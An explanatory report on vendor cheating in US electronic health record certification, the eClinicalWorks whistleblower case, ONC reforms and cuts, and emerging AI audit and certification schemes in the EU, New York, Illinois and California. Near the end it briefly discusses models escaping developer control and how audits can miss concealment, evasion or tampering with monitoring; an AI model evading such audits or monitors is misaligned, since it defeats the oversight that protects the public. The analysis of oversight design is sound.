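Alex Permenter, Eric Rodighiero and Chris Wheeler, computer specialists in Macon, Georgia, sued eClinicalWorks in October 2018, less than a year and a half after the first settlement. Their company supports about 200 medical providers, most of them eClinicalWorks customers. While trying to fix their customers' software that year, they had looked at source code that eClinicalWorks had left unencrypted on the customers' servers. They allege that someone without a username or password could read and alter patients' records, and that ordinary users could make themselves administrators. They also claim to have recovered half of the users' passwords within twenty seconds.

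These allegations differ from those in Delaney's case, as one of eClinicalWorks's lawyers pointed out in court. The lawyer described the earlier allegation as designing software to cheat a test known in advance. The Georgia plaintiffs accused the company of attesting to security it did not have. A tester who logs in normally and follows a script would have had little chance of noticing the alleged gaps.

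The Department of Justice told eClinicalWorks to fix the flaws immediately. The company dealt with some of them within twelve hours and issued its first security patch. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Order* (2022), which let the case proceed, records the plaintiffs' allegation that the patch created only the "illusion" of a repair for one flaw. In 2021, the plaintiffs reported that vulnerabilities the company had supposedly patched had returned in a later version, and the overseer confirmed several of them. The overseer added that eClinicalWorks had fixed each problem, was fixing it, or did not consider it a security risk.

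The government investigated for almost three years before declining to join the suit in October 2021. The plaintiffs could continue without it, but only with their own lawyers. The decision may suggest that the government doubted the case, but it did not clear eClinicalWorks. Eight days later, the Department of Justice wrote to the company about specific vulnerabilities that still needed attention.

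#### Passing the test was not enough

eClinicalWorks asked the court to reject the claims without a trial. It did not seek a ruling that the flaws did not exist, nor did it concede that they did. It argued that the plaintiffs had shown at most a reasonable difference of opinion about whether the software met the criteria, and it pointed out that the product had passed its certifier's tests in April 2021.

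Judge Marc Treadwell gave the test result little weight because it came more than three years after the company obtained the certificate. More importantly, he held that a vendor promises more than that its software will pass the test. Vendors assure ONC that their technology meets the requirements "whether or not it is tested", and they must disclose any known problems that might affect compliance. A vendor that prepares only for the test script can therefore pass honestly and still sign a false attestation.

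This reasoning requires criteria precise enough for an attestation to be true or false. eClinicalWorks relied on an earlier case about doctors who certify that a patient is dying, in which a court had held that a sincere clinical judgment is not false merely because another doctor disagrees. Treadwell found the certification criteria different because qualified experts can check whether software meets them. One criterion, for example, requires software either to encrypt patient data stored on a user's computer or to avoid storing it there. eClinicalWorks admitted designing its software to leave unencrypted copies of heart tests on office computers, a practice that lasted from 2010 until 2021. One of its witnesses called this a temporary workaround for a bug. The company argued that the practice affected only clinicians who used those tests, but Treadwell concluded that a reasonable jury could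 find the attestation false.

eClinicalWorks also argued that its attestations could not have mattered, because the government knew about the allegations and neither withdrew the certificate nor stopped paying. This was its strongest argument, since a government that keeps paying for something it knows is defective may not care much about the defect. But Treadwell noted that knowing about an allegation is different from knowing it is true, and that there was evidence the company had given the overseer inaccurate information. The government had also repeatedly pressed the company to fix the flaws, and the Department of Justice suggested that Medicare was arguably obliged to keep paying innocent doctors while the software remained certified.

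The claim based on certification therefore survived. Treadwell rejected a broader claim that the software had caused doctors to falsely certify that they complied with federal security rules for health information. eClinicalWorks had never attested to those rules to obtain its certificate, and doctors are responsible for their own compliance. The plaintiffs also had not identified any practice that was breaking the rules when it submitted a claim. A vendor's liability thus depended on what it had attested to.

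Treadwell also rejected eClinicalWorks's argument that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue on the government's behalf. Every federal appeals court that had considered the question by June 2025 had upheld such suits, but a district court in Florida ruled against them in 2024. If that view prevailed, private people could no longer bring these suits, which had made up most of the cases against vendors in the certification programme.

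#### Hidden evidence and a confidential ending

On 3 June, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Order* (2026) sanctioned eClinicalWorks for withholding evidence, the fourth time Judge Treadwell had done so. One earlier sanction concerned more than 11,000 internal records about security problems and improvements, which the company said it had left out by mistake.

The June order concerned a consulting firm that had tested the software for eClinicalWorks's lawyers and confirmed some of the plaintiffs' allegations. The company's expert witness worked for the same firm. The lawyers insisted that he had been kept apart from the consultants, but he had copied some of their work into his report, and their results partly contradicted his conclusions. Treadwell found that the company had acted in bad faith and "repeatedly lied" to the plaintiffs and the court. He held that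 it shared the blame with its lawyers because two of its officials had known of the expert's involvement.

Treadwell excluded the expert and one of the consultants, and allowed the plaintiffs to use the hidden work at trial. He wrote that entering judgment against the company seemed appropriate, but decided against it because the plaintiffs believed they could prove damages of $106.2 million before tripling. He conceded that he would not have hesitated in a case worth $1 million. A year earlier, the plaintiffs had cited an estimate of up to $388 million.

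The case settled during the trial, at the end of July 2026, on confidential terms, so eClinicalWorks's customers do not know what it paid or whether it agreed to change the software. The company had denied the allegations throughout, and the jury never decided whether its attestations were false. In September, Treadwell ordered the company's two law firms, Kirkland & Ellis and Skadden, to pay $2 million to fund ethics teaching at Georgia's law schools, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *$2M fine for law firms over ‘widespread, long-running cover-up’ in Georgia case* (2026).

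## What did the government change afterwards, and did it help?

In October 2016, seven months before the first settlement, in which eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million, ONC issued the first reform, a rule that let it investigate certified products itself instead of leaving the job to the certifiers. Congress gave vendors new duties that December, and ONC wrote them into its rules in 2020. But ONC dropped laboratory testing for many criteria in 2017, and in October 2026 it cut back several of the newer requirements. Real-world testing was the only reform designed to check routinely whether the product customers used worked like the one the laboratory had tested, and ONC let the vendors design and run those tests.

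### Direct review

Before 2016, ONC relied on the certification bodies to act against a faulty product. To withdraw a certificate, a certifier had to reverse its own decision and upset a customer. The 2016 Enhanced Oversight and Accountability rule gave ONC the power of direct review. ONC can now demand an explanation from the vendor, require a plan to correct the fault, and suspend or terminate the certificate. It can treat a failure in a clinic as a failure to conform, even if the product passed its laboratory test. ONC intended the power mainly for risks to public health or safety, and for problems that a certifier could not investigate effectively.

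In principle, direct review covers most of the alleged tricks. Typing in sixteen drug codes or using an add-on only for the test would not help a vendor once an investigator looked at a customer's system. Direct review also covers Practice Fusion's alleged decision to disable data export after certification. But ONC can review a problem only after learning of it, and the rule did not set up unannounced tests to find problems.

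ONC used the power against eClinicalWorks in December 2020, when it opened a review of version 11 of the company's software over the electronic prescribing criterion. This was the same function for which the company had allegedly typed in the codes in 2013. When the review began, version 11 had been certified for three years, and the company was already under an outside overseer. The review lasted eighteen months, until eClinicalWorks withdrew the version in June 2022.

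The review may have lasted as long as it did because terminating the certificate earlier would have hurt the company's customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, version 11 was the company's only relevant product certified to the 2015 Edition until 28 December 2021. If ONC had terminated its certificate during the first year of the review, customers would have had no certified version to move to, and their Medicare scores would have suffered. Direct review therefore has the same weakness as excluding a vendor from federal programmes, because in both cases the penalty is harder to use against a vendor with more customers.

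ONC can also investigate only what the certification criteria cover. According to evidence in the District Court's order, a fault outside them has "no program-related connection" and ONC would not act on it. Software that meets every criterion but is dangerous to use could escape review, and whenever ONC removes a criterion, it also gives up its power to investigate that function.

### Letting vendors vouch for themselves

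ONC loosened its certification requirements in September 2017, less than four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement. It announced that vendors could declare that their own products met the requirements, without a laboratory test, for more than half of the 2015 Edition's criteria. ONC wanted to reduce the cost of certification and let the laboratories concentrate on whether products could exchange records. In the same announcement, it stopped requiring certifiers to check products at random.

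Self-declaration prevents hard-coding only by removing the test. A vendor whose software lacks a function no longer needs to build a screen or type in codes to deceive a tester, because it can simply sign a statement that the software complies. The change also removed a check on honest vendors, since even an easily rigged test can reveal that a developer has misunderstood a requirement.

The change is reasonable because the scripted tests took up vendors' and laboratories' time and, judging by these cases, seem to have done little to stop a determined cheat. A vendor that makes a false declaration is still making a false statement to the certifier, so it can still be liable under the False Claims Act. The case against it may even be easier to prove, because it cannot defend itself by pointing to a passed test, as eClinicalWorks did in Georgia.

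That argument depends on somebody discovering false declarations. ONC could have used the time it saved to randomly check installed products, which would have given vendors a reason to be careful about what they signed. Instead, it dropped both the random checks and the testing of many functions, leaving those functions with no independent check unless somebody complained.

### Duties that continue after certification

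The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, made certification depend partly on how a vendor behaved after its software was certified. ONC's 2020 rule called these duties "conditions of certification". They include real-world testing, regular attestations and a ban on gag clauses. ONC later added a requirement to report on how customers use the software.

Some vendors' contracts had restricted what customers could say about a product, including whether they could share screenshots. The 2020 rule banned most such restrictions on subjects such as a product's usability, security and ability to exchange records. Vendors can still protect some intellectual property, but they cannot stop a customer from reporting a safety problem to the government.

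This reform suits the way the known cases began, since most of the first accusers in court had used or installed the software. It could help customers compare their experiences and realise that a fault affects other clinics too. It does not help with faults that customers cannot see. It also does not stop vendors from paying customers for recommendations, as eClinicalWorks and NextGen allegedly did, though other laws may prevent this.

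The vendor must also attest twice a year that it is meeting the conditions. Repeated attestations are useful against a vendor like NextGen, whose certificate from early 2013 allegedly supported its customers' claims for years. Each time, someone at the company has another chance to object. If nobody does and the attestation is false, prosecutors have a more recent false statement to use. But an executive willing to sign one false attestation could also sign the next.

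The reports on use could have exposed some cheating without anyone having to complain. If a vendor disabled a function after certification, a report covering that function would show that nobody was using it. But ONC chose measures related to exchanging records, so the reports never covered most clinical functions. In April 2025, ONC stopped enforcing all but one of the measures, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its summary of a later proposal to make the change permanent. The remaining measure covers apps that draw data from certified software through a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources).

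#### Real-world testing

The 2020 rule required vendors to show each year that their products could exchange records in the kinds of clinics and hospitals that bought them. Each vendor wrote a plan for the coming year, choosing where and how to test and how to measure success. It sent the plan to its certifier, ran the tests during the year, and reported the results early the next year. The certifier checked that the documents were complete but did not repeat the tests. The results were due on the public register of certified products by 15 March, according to ONC's *Real World Testing*.

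Real-world testing examined products in use, so a vendor could not pass by showing a laboratory a special build. It therefore directly addressed the kind of cheating NextGen and Viztek were accused of. But it covered only functions that exchange data, such as electronic prescribing and the transfer of patient summaries. It would not have covered the drug-interaction warnings or audit log that allegedly failed in eClinicalWorks's software.

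Even for prescribing, the result depended on what the vendor chose to measure. Suppose a vendor takes 10,000 prescriptions from ten clinics and reports that pharmacies received 99 per cent of them. The eClinicalWorks software of 2015 might have done equally well, because its prescriptions reached pharmacies even though they lacked RxNorm codes. If the vendor had instead reported the share with a correct RxNorm code, the figure would have been close to zero. A vendor that knew the codes were missing would have had an obvious reason to choose the first measure.

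The results Handley and colleagues examined seem to have been as uninformative as this example suggests. Their finding is about the quality of the reports, so the products may have worked well, but neither buyers nor ONC could tell from the reports.

ONC (2024), a rule known as HTI-1, tightened the requirements for updated products that inherit an earlier version's certificate. Previously, if a version inherited its certificate after the annual cut-off for test plans, the vendor could leave it out of the next year's tests. The rule required vendors to include these versions in their results. This brought real-world testing a little closer to the product customers were using, but vendors still decided what to measure. ONC might have fixed the problem by prescribing the measures and having someone other than the vendor choose the clinics.

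In June 2025, ONC announced that it did not expect vendors to submit real world testing plans for 2026. It would not use direct review against a vendor solely for failing to submit one, according to its *Real World Testing Condition and Maintenance of Certification Requirements Enforcement Discretion Notice*. It also narrowed the results it expected in 2026. By then, the full scheme had produced results for only three years, 2022 to 2024.

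### Disclosure for predictive tools

HTI-1 also added requirements for predictive tools in certified software, including those that use AI. Such a tool might estimate a patient's risk of developing sepsis and suggest that a doctor act. Vendors had to show users standard information about each tool, often called a model card, covering its training data, validation and funding. They also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date. These requirements applied from January 2025, according to Drummond Group's *HTI-1 Final Rule*.

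Vendors wrote their own model cards, and no laboratory checked whether the tools were accurate. A vendor could have written a misleading card as easily as it could sign a false attestation. Still, a specific claim is easier to disprove than a general assurance. If a card said the developer had validated a tool on children, a hospital could ask for the results, and an employee who knew there were none could have reported a specific false claim.

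Twenty-two months after the requirements came into force, ONC decided to remove them.

### The 2026 cuts

The decision was part of a rule called HTI-5, which ONC proposed in December 2025 and published in final form on 28 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December and some parts on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. As of the start of December 2026, the cuts are final but not yet in force.

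According to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, the HTI-5 proposed rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including safety-enhanced design, which requires vendors to test certain functions with users. The final rule removed fewer than half as many. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter that favours the cuts, gives the most detailed account of the differences between the two rules.

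| Requirement | Existing rules | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria | 60 | Remove 34, revise 7 | Remove 14, revise 7 |
| Privacy and security criteria | 13 | Remove all | Keep all |
| Real-world testing | Annual plans and results | Reduce both | No plans; results only for certain data interfaces |
| Safety-enhanced design | Tests with users | Remove | Attestation by the vendor |
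| Predictive tools | Model cards and risk management | Remove | Remove |

#### The case for cutting

ONC argues that the programme's accumulated requirements took up developers' time and kept new competitors out. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), it predicts that cheaper certification will give clinicians more products to choose from. It also wants to rebuild the programme around FHIR interfaces, which let one company's software request data from another's.

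That plan could make some cheating harder. If outside companies connect their own apps to a product every day, they will soon notice when its interface doesn't return the right data, and they have no reason to keep quiet. Users can see such a fault, as they could with the export function that eClinicalWorks's customers complained about, but not with the drug codes, which they never saw. An outside app would not reveal whether the software warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs, however.

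The government estimates the savings at $1.55 billion, most of which would go to developers through lower compliance and testing costs. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year for ever, discounted at 7 per cent a year. The yearly figure is close to the $106.2 million in damages, before tripling, that the Georgia whistleblowers hoped to prove over a single eClinicalWorks product. The old requirements would roughly have paid for themselves if they had prevented one such case a year, but there is little evidence that they prevented any.

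#### Objections and concessions

The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade group, welcomed the rule. It was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and dropped some proposals the association had raised concerns about. The association did not name those proposals. ONC also postponed its planned changes to the rules on information blocking, which restrict practices that obstruct access to patients' records.

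Clinicians and hospitals were most successful in defending the privacy and security criteria. Gayed reports that they feared that without these criteria they would have to check for the protections themselves, and that some vendors would drop the features to save money. Small and rural providers were especially worried because they have little power to demand these features in a contract. ONC kept all thirteen criteria after most commenters opposed removing them.

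Their objection is a good argument for certification in general. A small practice cannot examine source code, and it is no more able to test a drug-interaction check than encryption. Buyers' inability to check therefore seems to justify federal rules for other functions that affect patients' safety as much as it does for security. Keeping the criteria also preserved ONC's power to investigate security faults and vendors' liability for false attestations about them, the central issue in the Georgia case.

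ONC was less receptive to objections about predictive tools. It had not seen benefits from the model cards that justified their cost, and it concluded that clinicians working under pressure made little use of them. Both may be true, but the requirements had been in force for less than two years. Hospital staff who choose and monitor these tools could also read the cards, and they have more time and more reason to study them than a doctor in the middle of a consultation.

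Clinicians' lack of interest is an even weaker reason for dropping the risk-management requirements. According to Pennic, the final rule ends certification audits of how vendors monitor "model drift", the loss of accuracy that can occur when the mix of patients or medical practice changes. That monitoring could protect patients even if no doctor opened a model card. Gayed says the change leaves these matters to the market, the Food and Drug Administration and existing anti-discrimination rules.

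The change to safety-enhanced design may also make vendors' work harder for outsiders to check, a drawback that the savings estimate leaves out. Vendors had to report the old user tests, which let Ratwani's team show how weak those tests were. If a vendor only attests that it followed a sound design process, outside researchers will have much less to examine.

### Has there been less cheating since?

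None of the known settlements concerns a product certified after December 2017, but that may only reflect how long these cases take. The earlier ones took between about four and more than ten years to get from certificate to settlement. At that pace, a settlement over cheating in 2022, when real-world testing began, would come between 2026 and some time after 2032.

A real decline would also be hard to credit to the reforms, because vendors had less reason to rush for certification once Medicare's incentive payments ended, and they had seen how much eClinicalWorks had to pay.

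The reforms did not change who selects and pays the testers. According to the District Court, Drummond Group has been both the testing laboratory and the certification body for eClinicalWorks since 2017. During that time, version 11 was certified, ONC reviewed it, and the company decided to withdraw it.

The product a vendor sells can therefore still differ from the one that was tested. Direct review lets ONC deal with a difference once someone has pointed it out, and the ban on gag clauses makes it easier for customers to point one out. Real-world testing might have reduced the differences further if ONC had set the measures and checked the results. From 28 December 2026, vendors will no longer have to plan those tests, and they will report results only for certain data interfaces.

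## What forms of AI certification and audit exist or are proposed?

In 2026, while ONC was cutting its requirements for health records software, two American states created outside checks on AI. In July, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, and in September California set up a voluntary scheme for approving AI verifiers. The European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk AI that summer, but the European Commission gained the power to evaluate the most general models itself.

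These schemes check different things. A capability certificate states what a system can do, for example that an EHR product can send standard drug codes. A safety certificate states that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use. An audit of procedures examines whether a company does what the law or its own policies require. A developer could pass such an audit by running the tests for dangerous knowledge that it had promised, even if those tests were too weak to find any.

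### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act classes systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself by reviewing its own quality controls and technical documents. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system.

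Outside firms called notified bodies assess certain biometric systems, and AI inside products that already need independent assessment, such as many medical devices. National authorities approve and monitor these firms. But the provider chooses its notified body and pays the fees, much as an EHR vendor chose its certifier.

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. That was nine days before the original deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before they had to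 comply. That is a sensible reason, because a provider assessing itself against vague requirements could approve almost anything in good faith.

When the rules apply, most high-risk systems will reach the market on their vendors' own declarations, much as EHR modules did after ONC replaced many laboratory tests with such declarations in 2017. National authorities can later demand documents and impose fines, so a false declaration carries some risk, but someone must first suspect that it is false.

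ComplexDiscovery reported that the delay did not affect the date, 2 August 2026, on which the Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amending law expanded that role. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

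This is the only scheme described here in which a public authority chooses the evaluator without the developer's input. However, it is an enforcement power rather than a form of certification. The Commission does not have to evaluate every model before release, so a model's release does not imply that it passed an evaluation.

### Audits that the law requires

New York City has required AI audits the longest. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026). Langley works for a company that sells these audits.

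The auditor calculates how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6 (30 divided by 50). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has met its audit duty once it publishes the figure, although the figure might help a rejected candidate who sues for discrimination.

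The audit also doesn't test whether the tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. The app could still have a perfect impact ratio if it gave men and women equally meaningless scores.

The employer picks and pays the auditor, who must not have helped develop or use the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The city does not license auditors, and the law does not give them a right to inspect the software. They can do the calculation from the employer's records of who applied and how the tool scored each applicant.

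Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, less than 5 per cent. Only 13 had posted the required notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

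In December 2025, the New York state comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's reviews and its handling of complaints. The department has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

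Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well here, because candidates may not know that software played a part in the decision if the employer posts no notice. The fines are also small, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. An employer with an unfavorable audit result might well prefer risking a fine to publishing evidence for a discrimination suit.

#### Illinois

Illinois requires audits of the model's developer instead of the business using it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The term covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

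The act requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must explain how the developer defines, tests for and responds to dangerous capabilities. The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including by following its own framework. The legislature therefore sets the subjects, but the developer writes much of the standard it must meet. A developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. ONC's real-world testing had a similar weakness, because vendors chose their own measures of success.

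The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for a company protecting its model from theft, but they would make it harder to reconstruct the auditor's reasoning later.

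The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, so long as the fee does not depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The lead auditor must sign the results. The audit provisions do not create a body to license auditors or repeat their work.

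A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. It protects employees who report dangers or violations, but it does not let them sue on the government's behalf and share the proceeds, as the whistleblowers in the EHR cases did.

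The threshold may also leave out some important models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Illinois figure includes computing for later modifications as well as the original training. If Kaplan counted the same way, those models fall outside the act's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are.

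The audit requirement could still change before it takes effect. The act lets Illinois accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard if one is created. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the audit requirement also makes the act more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California's and New York's AI safety laws, which do not require audits.

### Voluntary verification

California came close to offering developers a much larger reward for passing. In 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless intentional misconduct caused the harm. A defendant with an affirmative defence can avoid liability even if the plaintiff proves everything in the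 complaint.

That version would have made a certificate extremely valuable, giving developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. A bad certificate would have had severe consequences, because an injured person would have had to overcome it as well as prove the case. But the prospect of legal protection might also have persuaded developers to accept scrutiny that no law required.

The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 dropped the defence. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm. A court can weigh the audit as evidence, much as Judge Treadwell weighed eClinicalWorks's passed test in the Georgia case and found that it proved little.

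The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the rules for choosing verifiers. Applicants will propose their own tests and methods, and the agency will decide whether each applicant is competent and independent. Developers will not have to use a verifier, but those that do may pay it market rates as long as payment does not depend on the result. The law does not give verifiers a right to see anything in particular, so they will have to negotiate access with the developers that hire them.

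Letting verifiers propose their methods has an advantage over ONC's approach, because a developer cannot rehearse a single public script if each verifier tests differently. But the developer can compare verifiers and hire the one whose tests its model is most likely to pass. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor work, but how well this deters lenient testing depends largely on how closely the agency reviews the audits.

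Newsom signed a companion bill on the same day. From 2029, auditors will have to join a public register before they can sell certain AI audits in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The bill calls these "covered AI audits", a term SB 813 also uses for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 also forbids audit firms from retaliating against whistleblowing employees, which could have helped InfoGard's tester if Wilson's account is right.

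Legislators weakened one safeguard in AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous twelve months. The final version has a general ban on relationships that would impair independence, but it bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. They can therefore start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends.

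In April 2026, Virginia ordered a legislative commission to study whether to create a framework for independent verifiers, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification*.

#### Laboratories for health AI

The closest descendant of EHR certification is a plan by the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. At the end of 2023, leaders of the coalition and officials from ONC and the Food and Drug Administration proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" in the medical journal JAMA. John Halamka, who had spoken at the 2014 hearing on EHR certification, co-wrote the proposal.

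A developer would submit a medical AI model to one of these laboratories, which would test it on patient records the developer had not used and report how well it performed for different groups of patients. Unlike an EHR vendor, the developer could not prepare the answers. In 2024, the coalition drafted requirements for certifying the laboratories, including rules on disclosing conflicts of interest.

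Critics objected to who would run the laboratories. Hospitals and technology companies build medical AI as well as buy it, so a laboratory connected to one coalition member might evaluate a competitor's product. Several Republican members of Congress raised this concern in 2024 and warned that large companies could use the scheme to keep smaller ones out. The health department's leadership publicly distanced itself from the coalition in 2025, making a laboratory's approval less likely to bring any official benefit.

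Another objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent laboratory, is that a model may predict sepsis well at one hospital but badly at another with different patients or habits of recording care. Scores varied widely among hospitals using Medi-Span, which suggests that a central test might reveal little about a particular hospital. Some researchers would therefore have each hospital test a model repeatedly on its own patients, although many small hospitals lack the staff to do it.

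### Audits with stated levels of confidence

The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. His slogan is that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of audit so that readers would know how much confidence an audit report deserved.

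| Level | Access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; training and test records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed models |
| 3, high | Full access to models; continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
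| 4, very high | Everything above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the best, and the second level soon for the leading developers. Early audits at the first level had already taken place. They expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought the third might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

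The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the cheapest audit would cost at least six times the $50,000 that ONC estimated for testing and certifying a complete EHR. That would be trivial for a leading AI developer but could be a serious expense for a small company whose model fell within the definition of frontier AI.

An audit would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can miss risks elsewhere. The public version of a model may have strong safeguards while employees use a more powerful version without them. A company may also make the same model more dangerous after the audit by switching on a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Under ONC's rules, by contrast, NextGen's certificate carried over to new versions based on the vendor's own assurances.

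At the second level, auditors would compare statistical "signatures" of the model they tested and the model customers use, to confirm that they match. They would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests. But auditors at this level would assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Deliberate deception was the central allegation in the EHR cases, so a second-level audit, which AVERI recommends for the near future, might miss similar deception by an AI company.

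Under new laws in Illinois and California, an auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support this rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Their proposal would also require somebody other than the audited company to pay for audits at the third level. For the lower levels, they wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

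They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. It would write standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. ONC's accreditors were meant to do something similar, but they approved firms that the inspector general later criticised. A new board would need to inspect completed audits as well as paperwork and qualifications.

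No law requires an AVERI audit. A good report might help a developer win government contracts or buy insurance, and the paper urges governments to write audits into their purchasing rules. Some of its many co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if governments agreed. That does not make the proposal wrong, and the paper's own conflict-of-interest rules would restrict some of its co-authors' employers.

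### Limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability and have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

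Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. If p₁ to p_N are those probabilities, the average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely words. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that models must not go below.

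As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. This safety milestone is much harder to put into a formula than the capability limits.

Perplexity has some advantages over the computing thresholds in the Illinois act. It reflects better training methods as well as larger machines, and one commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to counting compute for that reason. It also takes little compute to calculate. But companies' results would be comparable only if they all used the same text and counted words in the same way.

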